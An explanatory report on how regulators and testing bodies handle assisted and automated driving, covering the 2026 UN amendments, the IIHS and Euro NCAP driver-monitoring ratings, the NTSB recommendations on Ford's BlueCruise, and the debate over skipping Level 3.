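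In June 2026 a UN committee adopted a new series of amendments that let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026). Drivers can be hands-off during these manoeuvres on motorways, but must keep their hands on the wheel on other roads. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argues that drivers pay less attention as cars do more, and that looking at the road does not prove that they are ready to take over.

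Governments also raised doubts in the working party that drafted the changes. Norway's delegate said the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier version was safe enough. The task force's chair answered that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair invited delegations to send safety data.

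The weakest part of the process is that the rules began to allow more before anyone had measured how well drivers supervised the car under the previous ones. Letting drivers take their hands off the wheel may matter less than campaigners fear, because requiring hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes on the test track. Letting the car decide when to overtake is harder to defend on the experimental evidence, because it removes one of the few decisions that still require a motorway driver to check the mirrors.

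Another proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars with systems approved under the previous series omit hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. The working party amended it in May and sent it to a vote scheduled for November. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April under the existing regulation. The regulator kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request, Popa reports, so outsiders cannot judge what evidence it accepted on driver monitoring.

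### Consumer tests

Testing bodies that publish ratings can press for more than the law requires. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists one as acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two as marginal (GM's Super Cruise and a Nissan system) and the other 11 as poor. The requirements for a good rating include monitoring both the driver's gaze and hands and using several kinds of escalating alert. Ford's BlueCruise was rated poor, in results published less than two weeks after the Philadelphia crash.

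Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme, began grading assisted driving in 2020. It scores how well the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and counts only the lower score. This is based on the idea that more capable automation needs a better-supervised driver. A Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for driver engagement, so only the 36 counted.

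Both schemes reward features that should keep drivers attentive, but neither measures how many drivers respond when the automation fails. A carmaker could earn top marks for cameras and alerts and still sell a car whose drivers watch the road but don't take over when they need to.

### The safety board's recommendations

The United States has no federal performance standards for Level 2 systems. In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require that all new Level 2 cars have the stricter glance and phone detection it wanted from Ford and give drivers repeated alerts through more than one sense. It also wanted the cars to record what their Level 2 systems were doing and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash.

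The board's requests to Ford went beyond monitoring. Drivers could use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, and could set the speed up to 20 mph (32 km/h) above the limit. The board asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is engaged and to choose speed tolerances that suit what the system can do. These two changes are easier to justify than most of the remedies tested on drivers, because they still work when the driver doesn't respond. The same late reaction does less harm at a lower speed, as the Philadelphia figures showed.

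The board asked for replies within 90 days, by mid-July, but it cannot compel action. The same letters closed three 2017 recommendations on automation data, two of them addressed to NHTSA, with the classification "unacceptable action". *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Democratic member of Congress pressed the agency in September to deal with misuse of Tesla's systems. Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise in December. Levin, in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, reports that it will handle motorway merges and interchanges from one slip road to the next, still under the driver's supervision.

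### Whether to skip Level 3

GM's Sterling Anderson wants to skip Level 3. The argument for doing so is that Level 3 depends on its least reliable part, the driver. The car lets the driver stop paying attention and then needs the driver to take over, possibly an hour later. Experiments with rested volunteers are weak evidence of how many tired owners will respond. BMW and Mercedes have already pulled back from Level 3.

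The case for Level 3 is that the real alternative today is Level 2, which requires drivers to supervise the automation constantly, a task they do badly. A Level 3 driver may legally look away and gets a takeover request instead of a silent failure, and the car must handle emergencies and stop by itself. On the test track, nobody crashed after a takeover request. Manufacturers can also introduce Level 3 within narrow limits and widen them later. China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that include stronger requirements for user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

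The UN adopted new rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules allow both systems that need a person to resume control on request and systems that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software company Autocrypt. In the first type, the car must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safer state if nobody responds.

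The dispute therefore depends largely on how well the car can stop without help. If it can always reach a safe place, the takeover request is a convenience and the car is close to Level 4. If it can only brake in its own lane, the driver is still the main protection against a crash from behind. At the low speeds of BMW's system, the surrounding traffic is usually slow too, but at 130 km/h, a car that stops in a motorway lane depends on the next driver, or that driver's automation, to notice it in time.
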